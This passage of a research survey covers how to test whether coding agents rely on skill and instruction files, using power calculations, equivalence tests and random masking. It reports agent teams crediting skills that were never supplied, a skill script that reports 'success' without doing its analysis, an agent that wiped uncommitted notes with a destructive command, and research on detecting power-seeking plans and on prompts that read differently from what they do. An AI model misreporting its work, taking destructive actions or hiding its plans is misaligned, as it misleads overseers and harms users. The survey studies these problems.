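A recall of .90 looks impressive until one considers how many runs the signal flags. The skill changed the answer in about 34% of the runs. A program that flagged 95% of runs at random would therefore have a precision of about .34 and a recall of about .95, slightly better than the models' own claims on both measures. In general:

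precision / base rate = recall / share of runs flagged

Here the base rate is the share of all runs in which the answer changed. If both sides equal 1, a flagged run is as likely as any other to contain a changed answer. The ratio is about 0.95 for the models' claims and about 1.1 for mentions of the skill. But mentions flagged only about 250 runs, and only about eight more of those runs contained a changed answer than expected by chance.

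The base rate is a little uncertain because the twelve models' separate rates with the correct skill average about 29%, not 34%, and Hu and colleagues don't explain the difference. Even against 29%, the first, third and fourth signals would be only slightly better than guessing.

Two of the signals are also crude. A model can apply rules in their stated direction without writing "forward chain", and a cutoff at the median flags about half of the runs however many answers changed. Even a better reading of the reasoning would not show what the model would have answered without the skill, because a correct chain of deductions can look the same whether the model followed the skill or a habit from training.

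### Skills that nobody supplied

Hu and colleagues also had teams of agents solve the problems, with each agent in a different role. In one logic run, only the agent responsible for applying rules had the Forward Chaining skill. The team answered correctly, but got the answer wrong when the researchers removed the skill. When asked afterwards, the team named the right agent but credited "logical reasoning" and "derivation" instead of Forward Chaining.

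Even when no agent had a skill, the teams named a skill or a source for one in most runs. In logic, they did so in at least 95% of runs for eleven of the twelve models and in 59% for the other. In mathematics, they did so in 77% to 100% of runs across six models.

The form may have encouraged this, because it asked which skills the team had used and which agent had supplied them. A team that wrote "logical reasoning" would presumably be counted as naming a skill, although it might only have been describing how it worked. The result shows that a filled-in answer about skill use is poor evidence that a skill was present, though it doesn't show that the teams invented skill files.

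### A retrieved skill in the log

A log is more reliable than a model's own account of whether an agent retrieved a skill, but it is easy to draw the wrong conclusion from a retrieval. In *Skill Following*, Cho and Park (2026) gave 17 models a search tool that returned the full text of up to three skills, and ran every task with and without it.

On 80 short programming tasks, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 31.6 percentage points higher on tasks where it retrieved a skill than on tasks where it didn't. But on the tasks where it retrieved one, it scored 9.1 points lower than it had on those same tasks without the retrieval tool. Llama-3.3-70B showed a larger reversal in mathematics. It scored 14.2 points higher on tasks where it retrieved a skill than on the others, but 39.4 points lower than it had on those same tasks without the tool. Cho and Park attribute such reversals to selection, since a model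 may retrieve skills for easier tasks.

GPT-5.5 then labeled 85 runs in which DeepSeek-V3.2 or Gemini-2.5-Flash-lite had retrieved a skill and failed a task that the same model could solve without the tool. GPT-5.5 was not shown whether the answer was right or what the model had answered without the tool. It most often labeled the model as having ignored the skill or worked independently of it, because the answer showed no clear sign of the skill's content.

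That label could be accurate even if the tool did harm. When Cho and Park made the search return uninformative text, the models still lost 10.2 and 5.0 points on tasks where they retrieved it, compared with 15.9 and 17.9 for the real skills. Searching and receiving extra text may therefore have caused part of the loss. Some of DeepSeek's failures had remnants of the tool call in the final answer, a fault unrelated to the skill's advice. Chance variation between runs probably also explains some of the 85 failures.

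### Explaining why a skill worked

Command-line tasks leave much longer traces than logic problems. Jiang and colleagues, who compared skill files with records of the same past attempts, used such traces to explain how skills help. They assembled 528 sets of three runs. Each set contained one run of a task with no past experience, one with the records and one with the skill file. A judging model read the task, the skill, the outcomes and the beginning and end of each log. It then assigned the skill one of five roles:

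- *Procedural anchoring*: it supplied a usable procedure, order of steps, set of tools or plan for checking the work.
- *Knowledge injection*: it supplied facts about the subject that the agent lacked.
- *Failure warning*: it described a pitfall that the agent then avoided.
- *None*: the agent didn't use it in a meaningful way.
- *Counterproductive*: it misled the agent or made the run worse.

The earlier figures of 65.7% for procedural anchoring and 4.5% for knowledge injection come from these labels. Jiang and colleagues conclude from the figures that skills mostly stabilize an agent's actions and seldom supply missing facts.

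In one of their examples, agents had to make a web shop's checkout respond in under 800 milliseconds without skipping a call to an outside service. The agent with no past experience skipped the call. The agent with the records waited for two requests to finish before starting a third, and its checkout took 915 milliseconds. The agent with the skill file had an instruction to start a dependent request as soon as the information it needs arrives. Its code did this, and its checkout took about 710 milliseconds. The match between the instruction and the code in the trace makes it plausible that the skill helped, although an agent could also know this technique from training.

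The judge's labels are weaker evidence than this example suggests. The judge classed 61.6% of the runs with a skill file as successes guided by the skill and only 0.2% as successes the agent achieved on its own. Yet the overall success rate was only slightly higher with skill files (61.9%) than with no past experience (59.1%). The difference is 15 runs out of 528, with a 95% interval from a loss of 2.3 points to a gain of 8.0. Skills may have turned more than 15 failures into successes and caused other runs to fail, but most of the successes credited to a skill would probably have occurred without it.

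The judge also labeled 10.4% of the runs without a skill file from the researchers as skill-guided successes. Some benchmark environments may contain their own skills, which would explain this. If they don't, the judge, like the agent teams, credited skills that weren't there.

A person checked part of the labeling and agreed with the model on 95.8% of the assignments to categories of success and failure. That check didn't cover the five roles, so the 65.7% and 4.5% come from the judging model alone. The line between procedure and knowledge is also unclear. In the shop's skill file, "create the migration with `make migration`" is a step, but it also tells the agent that the command exists.

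The earlier comparison with a brief plan, on 26 command-line tasks, is better evidence that the skills' content mattered. It also included a testing template and the records of past attempts, with five runs per task in each condition:

| Guidance | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 50.0% |
| Short plan based on the task's instructions | 47.7% |
| Template for testing the work, based on past attempts | 59.2% |
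| Records of past attempts | 62.3% |
| Skill file based on past attempts | 79.2% |

The skill file's 20-point lead over the testing template is hard to attribute to chance, so general encouragement to plan or test doesn't seem to explain the gain. But the skill file probably contained both more procedures and more facts than the template, so the experiment can't show which of the two gave it the advantage.

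In another test, Jiang and colleagues gave agents a pool of skills that included the ones meant for the task, then parsed the logs to see which skills the agents opened or invoked. As the pool grew from 5 skills to 100, the share of opened or invoked skills that were meant for the task fell from 29.6% to 3.3%, while the success rate rose from 36.4% to 39.3%. The researchers conclude that an agent can succeed without using exactly the right skill, since related skills can also help.

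Much of that fall may come from how they counted use. Gemini's figures are close to what the parser would produce if it counted the whole pool as used in about two-thirds of runs and found no correct skill in the rest. An agent that displays every file with one command could cause this pattern. In that case, the falling percentage would mostly reflect the size of the pool and would be weak evidence of which skills guided the work.

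### Instructions that leave a mark

A trace is most informative when a skill prescribes something specific enough to check, such as a command or a file path. Han, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-Use*, built a benchmark around such requirements, with 79 published skills and 177 tasks. They ran eight models in two harnesses and scored three things for each run:

- *Trigger* (*g*): 1 if the agent opened the relevant skill, 0 if it didn't.
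- *Compliance* (*C*): the weighted share of required steps the agent carried out.
- *Boundary* (*B*): the weighted share of the skill's prohibitions it respected.

score = *g* × (0.7*C* + 0.3*B*)

Where possible, a program checks the files the agent produced and the recorded fields of its tool calls. An agent therefore gets no credit for writing that it ran a test. A judging model handles only the requirements that a program can't check reliably.

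Zhu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *SkillCoach*, build the same principle into a formula for following a skill:

score = Σ *w*ₖ*c*ₖ*m*ₖ / Σ *w*ₖ

For each step *k*, *w*ₖ is its importance, *c*ₖ is how completely the agent carried it out (0, 0.5 or 1), and *m*ₖ is 1 if the trace supports this and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the three rules in the shop's skill file count equally. An agent writes the migration by hand, includes a reverse step, and reports running the full test suite, but the log shows only the schema tests. Its score is 1/3 because only the reverse step earns credit.

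These are some of the *Skill-Use* results. The middle two columns cover only runs in which the agent opened the skill.

| Model and harness | Opened the skill | Required steps followed | Prohibitions respected | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, Claude Code | 97.2% | 62.5% | 72.3% | 0.613 |
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 96.6% | 49.0% | 70.9% | 0.503 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Code | 94.0% | 63.8% | 71.0% | 0.597 |
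| Claude Opus 4.8, Codex | 88.1% | 62.6% | 72.1% | 0.559 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Claude Code | 32.4% | 58.8% | 69.9% | 0.250 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Codex | 65.0% | 57.1% | 70.1% | 0.379 |

No combination scored higher than GPT-5.5 in Claude Code, and none followed more than 63.8% of the required steps after opening the skill. DeepSeek followed nearly as many steps as the leading models once it had opened a skill, but in Claude Code it opened one in only about a third of runs. Putting the full skill text into the agent's initial instructions mainly raised the trigger rate and made little difference to how well agents followed a skill they also opened themselves.

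Following a step still doesn't prove that the skill caused it. In Wang and colleagues' study of revised skill files, agents took the required action in 42% to 62% of runs before the new rule was added to the file. Han and colleagues tried to remove such cases in advance. They hid each skill, asked whether a strong model would meet its requirements from the task prompt and common practice alone, and dropped any requirement that the model would have met.

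The filter seems to have only partly worked. Four models, including DeepSeek, opened the skill in fewer than half of their Claude Code runs. The published averages imply that when these models didn't open the skill, they still carried out roughly a third of its required steps and respected about 60% of its prohibitions. When they did open it, they respected 46% to 70% of the prohibitions. The two groups of runs involve different tasks, because the agents chose when to open a skill. Even so, much of the score for respecting prohibitions probably reflects what the agents would have done without the skill.

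Han and colleagues also took 779 runs in which the agent opened the skill and compared them with runs of the same model on the same task without skills. Agents that scored below about 0.5 on skill use tended to complete less of the task than they did without skills, while those that scored higher tended to complete more. The researchers infer that following half a procedure is worse than having none, for example because an agent commits to an unfamiliar tool and never finishes the job.

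That is plausible, but the researchers only observed how closely agents followed the skills and didn't control it. An agent that crashes or runs out of time early will skip steps and fail the task even if the skill is harmless. An experimenter could test the explanation by giving agents either the whole procedure or only its first half, and comparing both with runs without the skill.

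## What does a null result show?

A null result means that an experiment detected no difference between two arms. The agent may have ignored the file, but it may also never have opened it, may already have known what it contained, or may have followed it closely and reached the same outcome. The file may also have had an effect too small for the experiment to detect. Further tests can tell these cases apart.

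### Seven explanations and a test for each

| Why the result didn't change | Test |
|---|---|
| The agent never loaded the file | Check the log, or paste the text into the prompt |
| The agent loaded the file and ignored it | Add a harmless instruction that no agent would follow by default, and look for the action |
| The agent had the same information from its training, the task statement or the repository | Remove the other source, or use a rule that exists nowhere else |
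| The model repaired the damaged text, as it often can with shuffled steps | Delete the passage, or damage it in a way that leaves no clues |
| The agent followed the file, but the outcome didn't depend on it | Compare actions, tokens and running time |
| The file helped on some tasks and hurt on others | Run each task several times per arm and compare task by task |
| The experiment had too few runs | Calculate the smallest effect it could have detected |

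The easiest thing to check is whether the agent opened the file. In *Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces* (2026), agents see each skill's name and description and choose which skills to read, and the log records a read only when an agent opens a skill. The study also counts runs in which the agent read nothing. Dropping these runs would bias the comparison, because agents choose when to open a skill, but keeping them dilutes the effect. If an agent opens a file in one run out of five, and the file raises the success rate by 15 percentage points in those runs, the average gain across all runs with the file available is only 3 points.

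If the agent did load the file, measuring adherence in both arms separates three more explanations. Suppose the online shop's skill file tells agents to run the full test suite, and the pass rate is the same with and without the file. These invented figures show how often agents run the full suite:

- If they do so in 90% of runs with the file and 88% without it, the rule is redundant.
- If they do so in 5% of runs with the file and 4% without it, they ignore the rule.
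- If they do so in 90% of runs with the file and 5% without it, they follow the rule, but the outcome doesn't depend on it.

Each rule needs its own check, because an agent can use part of a file and ignore the rest. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* therefore traces which procedures agents use, which they skip and which they supplement with their own steps.

If a rule is redundant, the experimenter may still want to know where else the agent got the same information. The experimenter can easily edit the task statement or delete the repository's documentation, but can't delete what the model learned in training. The closest substitute is to test a rule that the model can't have learned, like the conventions that Sha and colleagues invented. Skills helped with those conventions but not on ordinary programming tasks, so a null result on familiar work is weak evidence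 about files that contain private conventions.

### How many runs a comparison needs

*Power* is the probability that an experiment will detect a difference of a given size if that difference exists. Experimenters usually aim for 80%. For two arms with separate sets of runs, the number of runs per arm is approximately:

*n* ≈ 2(1.96 + 0.84)² *p*(1 − *p*)/δ²

Here *p* is the pass rate and δ is the difference to detect, both as proportions. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%. The term *p*(1 − *p*) is the variance of one pass-or-fail result, and the 2 is there because both arms contribute noise. At a pass rate of 67%, detecting a difference of 3 points takes

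2 × 7.84 × 0.67 × 0.33/0.03² ≈ 3,850 runs per arm.

Since δ is squared, halving the difference quadruples the number of runs:

| Difference to detect at a 67% pass rate | Runs per arm |
|---|---|
| 20 points | 87 |
| 10 points | 350 |
| 5 points | 1,390 |
| 3 points | 3,850 |

Few of the studies described so far have this many runs. If an agent attempts the 138 CtxBench tasks once per arm, and the analysis ignores that both arms had the same tasks, the comparison can reliably detect only a difference of about 16 points or more.

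Using that fact lowers the requirement considerably. Jarmak gives the variance of the average difference between two arms, *x* and *y*, over *n* shared tasks:

variance = (*s*ₓ² + *s*ᵧ² − 2Cov(*x*, *y*))/*n*

The first two terms are the variances of the results in each arm. The covariance, Cov(*x*, *y*), is large when both arms pass the easy tasks and fail the hard ones, and subtracting it removes the noise that comes from differences in difficulty. For pass-or-fail results and small differences, the part in parentheses is close to *c*, the share of tasks with different outcomes in the two arms. The number of tasks needed is then:

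*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² *c*/δ²

If the two results on each task were unrelated, *c* would be 2*p*(1 − *p*), or 44% at a 67% pass rate, and the formula would again give 3,850. In practice, *c* is usually much lower. In Huang's data-science study, 49 of 504 outcomes (9.7%) differed between the real skill and the office-supply placebo. At that rate, detecting a 3-point difference takes about 850 pairs of runs.

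The pairs are valid only if both arms start from the same state. Jarmak rejected one of her own designs because one arm altered the repository before the agent saw it, so the two agents had different tasks under the same label.

Tasks that an agent always passes or always fails add nothing to the comparison, and which tasks these are depends on the agent. Of the 15 tasks that Khatri gave to both Claude Code and Codex, six had mixed results for only one of the two agents. On four tasks that were borderline for Codex, it passed 58% of runs without the instruction file and 42% with it. Khatri takes this as evidence that the null result holds on tasks where an effect could have shown up. But each arm had only 12 of these runs, so the gap is two runs, and the test could easily have missed a real benefit.

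An experimenter with a fixed budget has to choose between more tasks and more repeats of each task. Repeats reduce the noise in each task's result, but finding out whether the effect extends beyond the tasks tested requires more tasks. Khatri estimates that detecting a 10-point difference with 80% power would take 120 to 200 tasks. In his simulation with 17 tasks, going from 3 repeats to 10 raised the chance of detecting a 15-point difference from 13% to 58%, which seems to contradict his conclusion that extra repeats barely help.

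Small studies can also mislead when they find an effect. Jarmak points out that their significant estimates tend to be exaggerated, because only unusually large estimates reach significance.

### Showing that an effect is small

A test can fail to detect a difference even when there is one. If an agent passes 13 of 20 tasks with a file and 13 of 20 other tasks without it, the observed difference is zero, but the 95% interval runs from about −30 to +30 percentage points, so the file could be very useful or very harmful.

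*Equivalence testing* reverses the usual null hypothesis by assuming that the arms differ enough to matter. The experimenter first chooses a margin, the smallest difference that would matter, and then runs two one-sided tests. One tests whether the data rule out a true difference at or below the negative margin, and the other tests whether they rule out one at or above the positive margin. If the data rule out both, the experimenter can call the arms equivalent within that margin.

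An equivalence test amounts to checking whether a confidence interval fits inside the margins. The usual version uses two one-sided tests, each with a 5% error rate, which corresponds to a 90% interval. Khatri used the stricter 95% interval in his study of instruction files.

In Huang's study, the real skill beat the placebo by 0.6 points, with a 95% interval from −2.2 to +3.4. The whole interval lies within ±5 points, so the two files are equivalent within that margin. But it is too wide to show equivalence within 2 points, and the skill's content might still help by about 3 points or hurt by about 2.

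With a margin of ±3, the conclusion depends on which interval is used. The 95% interval extends 0.4 points beyond the margin, while the 90% interval, assuming normally distributed errors, runs from about −1.75 to +2.95 and just fits. Someone who chose the margin and the interval after seeing the data could report either conclusion, so both have to be chosen beforehand.

The margin should depend on the decision that the experiment will inform. Huang's full skill raised the average input from 287 to 1,293 tokens, and a developer might accept that increase only for a gain of at least 3 points. The interval for the difference between the skill and no skill runs from −3.8 to +2.0. It excludes a gain of 3 points, so this developer has enough reason to leave the skill out of these prompts. The developer needs only one of the two tests, because the decision is the same whether the skill is useless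 or slightly harmful.

### Two runs of the same arm also differ

Agents' results vary from run to run even when nothing in the experiment changes. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured this in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, using the 500 programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They ran all twelve combinations of three models, two harnesses and two temperature settings ten times each. (Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next token.) Within a single combination, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points.

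Setting the temperature to zero, which should make the model always pick the most likely token, didn't remove the variation. Hardware rounding and the way a server groups requests can still change a token, which may then change everything after it. In one example at temperature zero, two runs shared their first 93 tokens, then one continued "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". The first searched a single file, put its patch in the wrong place and failed, while the second searched a whole directory and solved the task.

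An average score can hide most of the variation between runs. One of the agents solved 34.4% of the tasks per run on average. Over five attempts, it would solve 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% every time, so about 37% of the tasks would have mixed results. *AgentLens* (2026) reports the same contrast for another coding benchmark. The overall scores of five runs with the same setup had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale, yet 16 of the 32 test cases passed in some runs and failed in others.

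Developers who test a file on one recurring task of their own face more noise, because they have no other tasks to average over. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) ran six pairings of agent and model 52 times each on the task of improving a program that predicts flight delays. The program's score was the chance that it would rank a delayed flight above a punctual one. Within a typical pairing, the score's standard deviation was 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst pairings' averages. When they compared only three runs per pairing, the weaker pairing came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. They estimate that telling the agents apart would take 39 to 113 runs of each.

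This variation between runs also inflates measured reliance. Unless the experimenter fixes the model's random state, which Hu and colleagues did only where possible, the figure includes answers that would have changed if the same run had been repeated unchanged.

Suppose an agent answers 100 questions with a skill and again without it, and 30 answers differ. The experimenter then repeats the run without the skill, and 24 answers differ between the two runs without it. Removing the skill therefore changed only 6 more answers than repeating the run did, so a reliance figure of 30% greatly overstates the skill's influence.

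Repeating one arm is enough only if both arms are about equally variable. Imagine an agent that passes every task half the time without a file and all the time with it. Two runs without the file disagree on 50% of the tasks. A run with the file and a run without it also disagree on 50%, so subtracting one from the other gives zero, although the file has doubled the pass rate. The solution is to repeat both arms:

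excess reliance = disagreement between arms − average disagreement within arms

Runs with the file never differ from each other, so the average disagreement rate within the arms is (50% + 0%)/2, or 25%. Excess reliance is therefore 25 points.

The same idea can show whether gains and losses are canceling out. One version of Huang's skills left out the reference notes but kept the worked examples. Compared with no skill, it turned 20 failures into passes and 19 passes into failures, changing 7.7% of the 504 outcomes for a net gain of one. Some of these changes are noise, and Huang's repeats help estimate how many. All three repeats agreed in 93.4% of cases. In the other 6.6%, one repeat disagreed with the other two, so two repeats picked at random would differ in two-thirds of those cases, or 4.4% of all cases. Huang's outcomes are majority results over three repeats, which should vary even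 less. The skills therefore probably did change some outcomes in both directions, although the average shows no effect.

### Removing one file from a library

Removing one skill file from a library can produce a null result even with unlimited runs if another file gives the same instruction. Suppose two of the shop's skill files tell agents to use `make migration`, and agents succeed on 80% of tasks with at least one of the files and on 50% with neither.

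| Files in the library | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Both | 80% |
| Only the first | 80% |
| Only the second | 80% |
| Neither | 50% |

Suppose an agent scores the same with either or both of two instruction files, but 30 points lower with neither. An experimenter who removes the files one at a time will find no change either time. That result is correct for someone who wants to delete a single file, but someone who concludes that neither file matters and deletes both will lower the agent's score by 30 points. The same can happen when a skill file and the project's documentation contain the same rule.

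Random masking avoids this by testing many random subsets of the library. If each file has a one-half chance of being in a subset, the four rows of the table are equally likely. Success is 80% when the first file is present. When it is absent, the second file is present half the time, so success averages (80% + 50%)/2 = 65%. The first file gets credit for the 15-point difference, and so does the second.

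The method also needs fewer runs than removing files one at a time, because every run provides information about every file. Detecting a 15-point difference here takes about 140 runs with a file and 140 without it, and the same 280 runs can test the whole library. Removing files one at a time requires a new set of runs for each file. However, testing 100 files at once should produce about five false alarms at the usual 5% level.

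Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Skills Help*, applied random masking to skills that agents had distilled from earlier tasks in AppWorld, the simulated set of everyday apps. For each skill *j* and task *i*, they calculate:

*C*(*j*, *i*) = average success on task *i* with skill *j* − average success on task *i* without skill *j*

Both averages run over random subsets of the other skills. The mean of a skill's scores across tasks estimates its overall value. To measure how much its effect varies, they take the range:

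*H*(*j*) = highest *C*(*j*, *i*) − lowest *C*(*j*, *i*)

Wang and colleagues tested each model on 15 tasks with 12 random subsets of its skills, for a total of 180 runs per model. Each skill had a 0.4 probability of being included in a subset. More than 90% of GPT-5.1's 103 skills had scores that varied by at least 0.40 across tasks. One skill told the agent to check that names in a note matched its contacts before requesting payments. It scored +0.50 on a task about shared expenses and −0.67 on a task that involved only one app, but its mean score was −0.03. They conclude that most skills help on some tasks and hurt on others, and that the average conceals this.

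The study's data can't establish that for individual skills. With 12 subsets, a skill is present in about five and absent from about seven, so a single score can have a standard deviation of up to 0.29. Across the 1,545 combinations of skill and task, dozens of scores as extreme as −0.67 could occur by chance. According to the study's appendix, skills with no effect would reach a range of 0.40 nearly 100% of the time. The near-zero means are uncertain too. If the errors on the 15 tasks were independent, a mean could have a standard error of up to 0.08, so a score of −0.03 doesn't rule out a moderate benefit or harm.

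Stronger evidence comes from using the scores to choose skills for new tasks. For each one, the researchers find the eight most similar tasks among the original 15, average each skill's scores on them, and hide the skills that seem likely to do harm. Their full method also rewrites some skills, drops others and adds five handwritten templates. These are success rates on two sets of new tasks:

| Model and task set | No skills | Original library | Full method |
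|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, normal | 61.9% | 67.3% | 77.4% |
| GPT-5.1, harder | 52.5% | 49.9% | 66.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3, normal | 69.1% | 78.0% | 83.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3, harder | 47.0% | 63.1% | 69.3% |

On both sets, all seven models did better with the full method than without skills. On a customer service benchmark, five improved and two stayed the same.

Only part of the gain comes from hiding skills. For GPT-5.1 on the normal set, the researchers attribute 6.0 points to the templates, 2.0 to rewriting and dropping skills, and 7.5 to hiding skills task by task. The 7.5 points correspond to about 13 of 168 tasks, so confirming them would require repeated runs. As a control, the researchers hid the skills with the best scores instead, and success fell by 4.7 points. This suggests that the scores contain some real information and that a shorter prompt doesn't explain the whole gain.

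At least one figure in the table is doubtful. For GPT-5.1 on the harder set, the study lists success rates of 88.9%, 68.7% and 71.3% at the three difficulty levels. No weighted average of these can be as low as 66.4%.

Random masking can also miss the effect of a rule that appears in many files. If five files contain the `make migration` rule and each is present with a probability of 0.4, a file gets credit only when the other four are absent. That happens in 0.6⁴, or 13%, of subsets, so each file scores 3.9 points although the rule adds 30. Wang and colleagues drop skills with a mean score within 10 points of zero, and a similar threshold could eliminate all five copies. An experimenter can avoid this by grouping files that contain the same rule and including or removing each group as a unit.

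## What can a reader infer from a skill store?

A *skill store* is all the skill files, instruction files and saved lessons that an agent can draw on. Tests like these take hundreds of runs, and most people who inspect a store just read it. Reading it shows what its authors wanted and which commands and tools they had in mind, but this is weaker evidence of what the agent will do, and weaker still of what the agent won't or can't do.

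### The case for reading

*Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2023) argues that agents built around a language model are easier to keep safe than other AI systems because people can read their goals. Such an agent stores its beliefs, goals and plans as sentences in files, and the surrounding program feeds these sentences to the model when the agent has to plan or act. In one example, a simulated character named Sam Moore wakes up with the goal of running in a local election and spends the day winning over voters. Anyone could learn of his plan by reading his memory file.

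Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini infer that people, or even weaker AI systems, could detect and disable an agent that was planning to seize power. In an illustrative calculation, they therefore lower from 40% to 4% the probability that an advanced AI's power-seeking would permanently disempower humanity.

They also consider the objection that the underlying model might have goals of its own. They reply that the model doesn't know its outputs control an agent, and that its weights don't change while the agent runs, so it would have to write any long-term plan into the memory files. The first point doesn't fit today's coding agents, because their tools and standing instructions make it obvious that the model is controlling an agent. The second point is stronger, but a model could also arrive at the same plan in each session without storing it.

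*SKILLGEN* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls a skill auditable because a person can inspect its procedure, revise it and test its effect before using it. The system writes a skill from an agent's past successes and failures, then runs the agent on the same tasks with and without the skill to find its net effect on the success rate. The skills raised average accuracy on new tasks for all eight models tested, by 3.3 to 10.1 percentage points. This comparison tests each skill as a whole, so a reader still doesn't know whether a particular line contributed.

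Metere (2026), in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, treats every skill as untrusted code until someone has verified it. A cryptographic signature shows who endorsed a file and reveals nothing about how an agent will behave with it. Metere therefore proposes four levels of verification:

- *Unverified*: a person must approve every irreversible action, such as sending an email.
- *Declared*: a trusted signer has examined the skill and vouches that its effects stay within a list of permitted actions. The agent can take those actions without asking.
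- *Tested*: the skill has also passed adversarial tests, in which every side effect had to match an approved action in the log.
- *Formal*: a machine-checked proof covers the skill's behavior. Metere describes this level as aspirational.

Careful reading is enough for the declared level, which gives the agent considerable freedom. In the online shop, if the signer had listed altering the database, the agent could do it without asking. But the harness also enforces the list, so an irreversible action the signer didn't foresee doesn't go ahead automatically.

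### Three inferences from the text

A person reading the shop's skill store might draw these conclusions:

- The store contains a rule to run the full test suite, so the agent will run it.
- The store contains nothing about deleting customer records, so the agent won't delete them.
- A developer deleted the note on exporting customer addresses, so the agent can no longer export them.

An experimenter can support the prediction about the test suite using only runs with the rule in place, on tasks that call for it. If the agent runs the full suite in 19 of 20 such runs, it will probably do so on similar tasks, whatever the cause. The experimenter also needs runs without the rule to claim that the rule causes the behavior or that editing the rule would change it.

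A rule's presence in a skill store isn't enough to predict that an agent will follow it. In *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, Aliabadi (2026) studied a store that three agent tools used for a job search, language study and paperwork. A written rule banned em-dashes in cover letters, but two older versions of Claude Sonnet still used one in 2 of 12 drafts. An automated check caught one of the two. The other run had no check, and the agent saved the letter with the dash in it.

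The conclusion about customer records is less secure, because much of what an agent does comes from its training and the user's request. An experimenter can look for the unwanted action on tasks that might provoke it. If it never occurs in *n* independent runs, the highest true rate *p* that is still plausible at the 95% level satisfies

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *n* is large.

Sixty runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 5%, and ruling out a rate above one in a thousand takes about 3,000 such runs. Aliabadi replayed an incident in which an agent had wiped uncommitted notes with a destructive command. Claude Sonnet 5.5 avoided the command in all six runs, but that result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 39%. Removing an agent's permission to delete records is much better evidence that it won't delete them than finding no mention of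 deletion in its files.

Before claiming that the agent can no longer export addresses, the experimenter should try to make it do so by asking directly, giving hints and allowing several attempts. Failure on ordinary tasks only shows that the agent doesn't export addresses by default. Other files may contain the same information, so the experimenter should remove all the files that contain it together. The agent might also rediscover the method. One of the island agents rediscovered the rock-throwing technique, which another agent mostly lost when researchers erased its notes.

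If a model wrote the deleted text itself, it may be able to write it again. Deleting a dangerous plan from an agent's memory is therefore of limited use while the goal behind the plan remains. Metere's proposal addresses part of the problem by requiring a person's approval before an agent changes a loaded skill.

### How informative is a line?

A line is informative about a behavior to the extent that the behavior is likelier with the line than without it:

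informativeness = P(behavior with the line) − P(behavior without the line)

Both probabilities have to come from the same model, harness and tasks. For a prohibition, the behavior is refraining from the forbidden action.

The rules that Zhu and colleagues tested against existing code score 98 points on this measure, because agents followed them in 59 of 60 runs and made the same choice in 0 of 60 runs without guidance. The success rate was near 68% with or without Huang's data-science skills, so they score about zero for the behavior "solves the task". They might still be informative about the steps a model takes.

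The probabilities of a behavior with and without the rule are more useful than the difference alone. A rule that describes what the agent does anyway scores about zero, but a reader who trusts it will usually predict the agent's behavior correctly. A rule that raises a behavior from 5% to 45% scores 40 points, but the agent still breaks it more than half the time, so a reader who expects compliance will usually be wrong.

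### Hidden faults and harmless ones

A skill's description can describe work that its code doesn't do. *SkillSpec* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) examined 515 skills from SkillsBench and a popular marketplace. Its tool uses a language model to infer what each step should do from the surrounding text, and what it would actually do from its own instructions or code. The tool then checks any mismatch in an isolated environment. Two researchers reviewed the results and confirmed 763 defects in 239 skills.

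More than half of these defects (417) were in bundled scripts, which a person who opens only SKILL.md won't see. One skill offers a security auditor with "deep analysis", but its script analyzes nothing, sets the status to "success" and returns an empty list of findings. In a skill for making audiobooks, the code that joins audio files also deletes the original pieces, which the surrounding text doesn't mention. That code is in SKILL.md itself, but a reader could easily skim past it.

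Readers can also find faults that do no harm, because a capable agent may notice a gap in the instructions and fill it. Zhang and colleagues warn that this hides defects from anyone who checks only the final result. The reviewers rejected 197 suspected faults in written workflows, 39 of them (20%) because the agent would repair the problem as it worked. A language model sorted the cases, so the share is approximate. A reader who spots a gap therefore can't assume that the agent will fail, though a weaker model might.

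Automated reading produces false findings and also misses real faults. The two reviewers confirmed only 61% of the defects that had passed the tool's own checks. Aliabadi tested how many faults a language model misses, using 47 statements in the store known to be out of date. A single audit by Claude Sonnet 5.5 found half of them on average, and nine audits by three models all missed the same 12. At least 93% of the findings in each audit were correct. Finding outdated documentation is different from finding a plan to seize power, but Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's proposal for automated detection needs an auditor that misses very little.

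### Prompts that don't mean what they seem to

Some earlier experiments found a much wider gap between how a prompt reads and what it does. *Prompt Waywardness* (Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) studied prompts made of numbers instead of words. A language model converts each word or piece of a word into a vector, a list of numbers. In prompt tuning, developers train a sequence of these vectors to make the model good at a task. To read the result, they can replace each vector with the word whose vector is closest.

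Khashabi and colleagues trained such prompts to do one task while reading as something else, by minimizing

task error + γ × distance from a chosen text

Here γ sets how closely the prompt must match the text. The experiments used 62 texts unrelated to the tasks, five classification datasets and a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. On four of the datasets, the prompts matched the chosen texts almost word for word and lost at most 2% accuracy compared with unconstrained prompts. One prompt sorted news articles by topic with 89% accuracy but read as an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts.

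This is possible because infinitely many vectors share the same closest word. The researchers warn that a harmless-looking translation could give customers a "false sense of security" about, for example, a system that discriminates against a minority when ranking résumés. The words in a skill file can't hide different vectors in this way, because the model receives the words themselves and each piece of text always has the same starting vector. The result would apply to a developer who tuned vectors and published only their translation.

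Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, worked with actual text, which brings their study closer to skill files. They collected 100 responses to an ordinary prompt, then searched for another string of text that made those responses as likely as possible. To measure how far apart two prompts are in effect, they averaged this difference over responses to the original:

log P(response given the original) − log P(response given the new prompt)

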